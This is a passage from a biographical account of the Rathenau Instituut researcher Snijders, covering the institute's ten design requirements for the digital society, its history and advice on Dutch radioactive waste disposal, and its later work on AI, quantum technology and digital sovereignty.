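The argument about public space is weaker without the supposed algorithm, which made removing homeless people from view look like an existing practice. The worry that people who can do this no longer share the same street is now reasonable but speculative. The example of Kijkduin still supports the other half of the argument, that a company can overwhelm a public place.

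### Ten requirements for the digital society

On 22 October 2020 the institute turned its research on VR, AR and voice technology into a manifesto, the Rathenau Instituut's *Stel nu 10 ontwerpeisen aan de digitale samenleving van morgen*. It names no individual authors, so the demands are the institute's. They are written as wishes of "we", the citizens:

1. We want to stay in charge of our digital bodies. The law should protect biometric data better.
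2. We want to be able to remain anonymous. The government should ban applications that identify people from a distance in public space.
3. We want control over our virtual identity. The government should make clear what people may do with a recording of someone else.
4. We want clarity about digital property, on the principle that what applies offline also applies online.
5. We want an inclusive digital world. Some voice systems, for instance, understand women less well than men.
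6. We want to be able to know that something is fake. Companies should tell users in advance.
7. We want protection against manipulation, through independent journalism, media skills and agreed limits on influence.
8. We want our health to remain unharmed. This requires more research and more protection by companies.
9. We want a digital market with fair power relations. The government should act as a stronger counterweight to the large technology companies.
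10. We want public spaces to remain public, with clear rules for digital content and a new etiquette.

Many of these demands come directly from the two reports, and the orcas and the Pokémon players reappear as examples. The second demand calls for a ban, whereas *Nep echt* asked only for a suspension until European rules arrived. The fifth and sixth demands cover inclusion and honesty about fakes, neither of which had its own rule among the eleven for AR.

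The tenth also refers to filtering out homeless people, but attributes the idea to an American satirist who was speculating about the future. The manifesto carries only its original date, but this wording is probably a later correction, because *Nep echt*, published that same month, still treated the story as fact.

The Rathenau Instituut announced a talk show on immersive technology at Dutch Design Week on 24 October 2020 and an online event on 26 November. The announcement names no speakers, so it does not show whether Snijders took part in either. He discussed the AR research in an interview with Groothuizen on the institute's website, which Snijders and colleagues refer to. The interview was about what an artist's way of working can add to research.

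## Radioactive waste, later digital themes and present role

Snijders's most recent known report for the institute, *A Matter of Time* (Berkers, Lagendijk and colleagues, 2023), took him back to environmental policy, the field of his doctorate. It describes how the Netherlands made decisions about its radioactive waste between 1945 and 2016. Snijders is the fourth of five authors, after Berkers, Vincent Lagendijk and Romy Dekker and before Rinie van Est. The full report came out in January 2023, in Dutch only, and an English summary followed in April.

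### A history written for a decision

The institute made the study with the Stichting Historie der Techniek, a foundation for the history of technology. The State Secretary for Infrastructure and Water Management, a junior minister, wanted advice on how the country should decide what to do with its radioactive waste in the long term, and the study was the first in a series of reports leading up to that advice. Berkers and colleagues drew ten insights from the past for present and future policy. The institute used a draft in dialogue sessions with experts and stakeholders, and published an account of those sessions on the same day as the study.

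Nothing indicates which of the five wrote which part, so it would be wrong to credit any of the ten insights to Snijders alone.

### The advice against waiting until 2100

Radioactive waste can remain dangerous for anywhere from a few hours to hundreds of thousands of years. Dutch waste goes to COVRA, the national storage organisation in Zeeland, which keeps it above ground for at least a century. The government wants to choose a final disposal method and a location around 2100. Around 2130 it would place whatever is still radioactive in a geological repository, several hundred metres down in a stable layer of salt or clay. It is also keeping open the option of sharing a site with other European countries.

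In *Taking steps together now*, the advice that concluded the series, the Rathenau Instituut calls it unwise and undesirable to postpone the decision until 2100. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because the government can use the time to save money for a repository, do research and learn from countries that are further ahead, and a better method may turn up. But a date so far away removes the urgency. In the meantime, suitable sites may become unavailable, research may fall behind, and the Netherlands may miss chances to work with other countries. Later generations would then have to deal with the consequences, although one of the government's four principles is that they should not carry unreasonable burdens. (The other three are to produce as little waste as possible, to manage it safely and to make those who cause it pay.) Plans for more nuclear energy may also increase the amount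 of waste.

The advice is based on five years of work. Besides the history, the institute studied how other European countries decide about their waste, which Dutch laws apply and what knowledge the decision requires. It also held workshops with experts and stakeholders and focus groups with citizens.

The main disagreement with the government is about where to begin. In late 2022 the State Secretary announced a roadmap for a final repository, which starts from the desired end point and reasons backwards. The institute would rather settle the next step and let the method and the date follow from it. It proposed five phases:

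1. **Initiation.** In five to ten years, the government draws up a disposal programme with broad public and political support.
2. **Development and siting.** Researchers develop the chosen methods, and the government works towards a location for each.
3. **Construction and operation.** Once there is a licence, the operator builds the facility and, if it proves safe, places the waste in it.
4. **Closure.** The parties agree how long it must remain possible to retrieve the waste, and how to close the facility.
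5. **After closure.** The site should stay safe without further effort, though the government may decide to keep monitoring the surroundings.

International organisations recommend a similar sequence for a geological repository. The institute's main addition is that the government would compare several methods in the first phase instead of developing only one. It might, for example, put high-level waste deep underground and less radioactive waste in a surface facility. Research on a surface facility may take less time, so each method would have its own timetable, and the government could drop any that turned out to be unsuitable. Comparing methods would also allow citizens to take part before the choice is made.

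At the start of each phase, the government would have to establish how it would make decisions, who could participate, what knowledge it needed and who would pay. The institute suggested that independent organisations could run public participation and draw up the research agenda. It also described the responsible ministry's staff and expertise as limited and advised the ministry to expand them.

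The objection to a distant deadline is convincing, but the alternative can drift just as easily as a process that ends in 2100, because it has no end date and only its first phase has an estimated length. The institute's safeguard is a regular evaluation, tied to the progress reports published every three years and the update of the national waste programme every ten years. This will help only if a government acts on the results. Studying several methods at once also means more work for a ministry that is already short of staff.

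Public support in the first phase may also prove fragile, because it is easier to agree on a national programme than on a repository near one's own village. The institute acknowledged that choosing a site has been socially and politically sensitive in other countries. It proposes involving local authorities and communities closely, with special attention to what they know and can find out. This is sensible, but it does not settle what happens if every suitable community refuses.

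The English summary of the advice lists no authors. Snijders's only documented work in the programme is on the history, and the recommendations are the institute's.

The Rathenau Instituut's board wrote in the annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), that the dialogues, publications and final advice had helped prompt a rethink of policy. The ministry was preparing new policy with NWO, the Dutch research council, to encourage broad, interdisciplinary research on radioactive waste disposal. This is the institute's assessment of its own influence. It had asked for a disposal programme, which would go much further than a research policy.

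### AI, quantum technology and digital sovereignty

There is no known article, interview or talk in which Snijders himself discusses quantum technology or European digital sovereignty, or in which AI is his main subject. He came closest in *Data is macht* (2017), where he wrote about self-improving machines and suggested that the Netherlands base its own data systems on European fundamental rights.

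A talk show on immersive technology at Dutch Design Week also touched on AI. The Rathenau Instituut's event page, *Enriching reality*, lists Snijders and van Est as the researchers who would receive the guests. It mentions facial recognition, the digital cloning of faces, and voice assistants that sound increasingly human. The page is undated, but its description fits the talk show of 24 October 2020. The organisers wrote the text, which contains no statement by Snijders.

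The following year, colleagues spoke for the institute on related subjects, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021* (2022). Mariëtte van Huijstee talked to journalists about AI-generated images, sound and text, and Petra Verhoef lectured to older people about AI in healthcare. Linda Kool, who co-wrote the VR report with Snijders, gave a talk in Amsterdam on control over our digital bodies.

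Bart Karstens, Bo Hijstek and Kool wrote the Rathenau Instituut's survey of quantum technology, *Quantum Technology in Society* (2023). One of their concerns was that a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects e-mail and bank traffic. They estimated that a superconducting quantum computer would need millions of physical qubits, its basic units, to do this. IBM's Osprey, which seemed to be the most advanced at the time, had 433. A follow-up project runs from October 2024 to December 2026, according to the institute's *Quantum technology*, which does not name the researchers.

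The Rathenau Instituut argues that public services and education depend too heavily on a few large technology companies from outside Europe. It presented this position on digital sovereignty, which it often calls "digital autonomy", to parliament in its *Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025). The institute's *From digital dependence to digital autonomy* called for different policy and purchasing choices to make room for other suppliers, and its *Van ‘klantreis’ naar mensenrechten* (2025) urged the government to reduce its dependence on big tech structurally. The board noticed the same weakness in the institute's own computer systems. Two reports from 2025 on these subjects list Quirine van Eeden, Karstens and van Huijstee as authors, and one also lists Roolvink, but neither lists Snijders.

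### Latest documented role

The last dated evidence of Snijders's work for the institute is the waste history of January 2023. It shows that he was an author, but not that the institute employed him at the time, since the institute wrote it with an outside foundation. The undated profile by Media & Learning presents his research on radioactive waste as current but does not name his employer. The profile probably dates from around 2020, when he was also publishing on sensors and immersive technology.

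There is little evidence from the years in between. The institute published thirteen reports in 2021, and its annual report for that year does not name Snijders as an author. He may still have worked there, because a study can take years to appear and the waste programme was long.

The Rathenau Instituut's undated *Our Staff* page, in a copy from February 2026, does not list Snijders. It still lists three of his four co-authors on the waste history, Lagendijk, Dekker and van Est. He had probably left by then, but there is no announcement of his departure, and his present employer is unknown.
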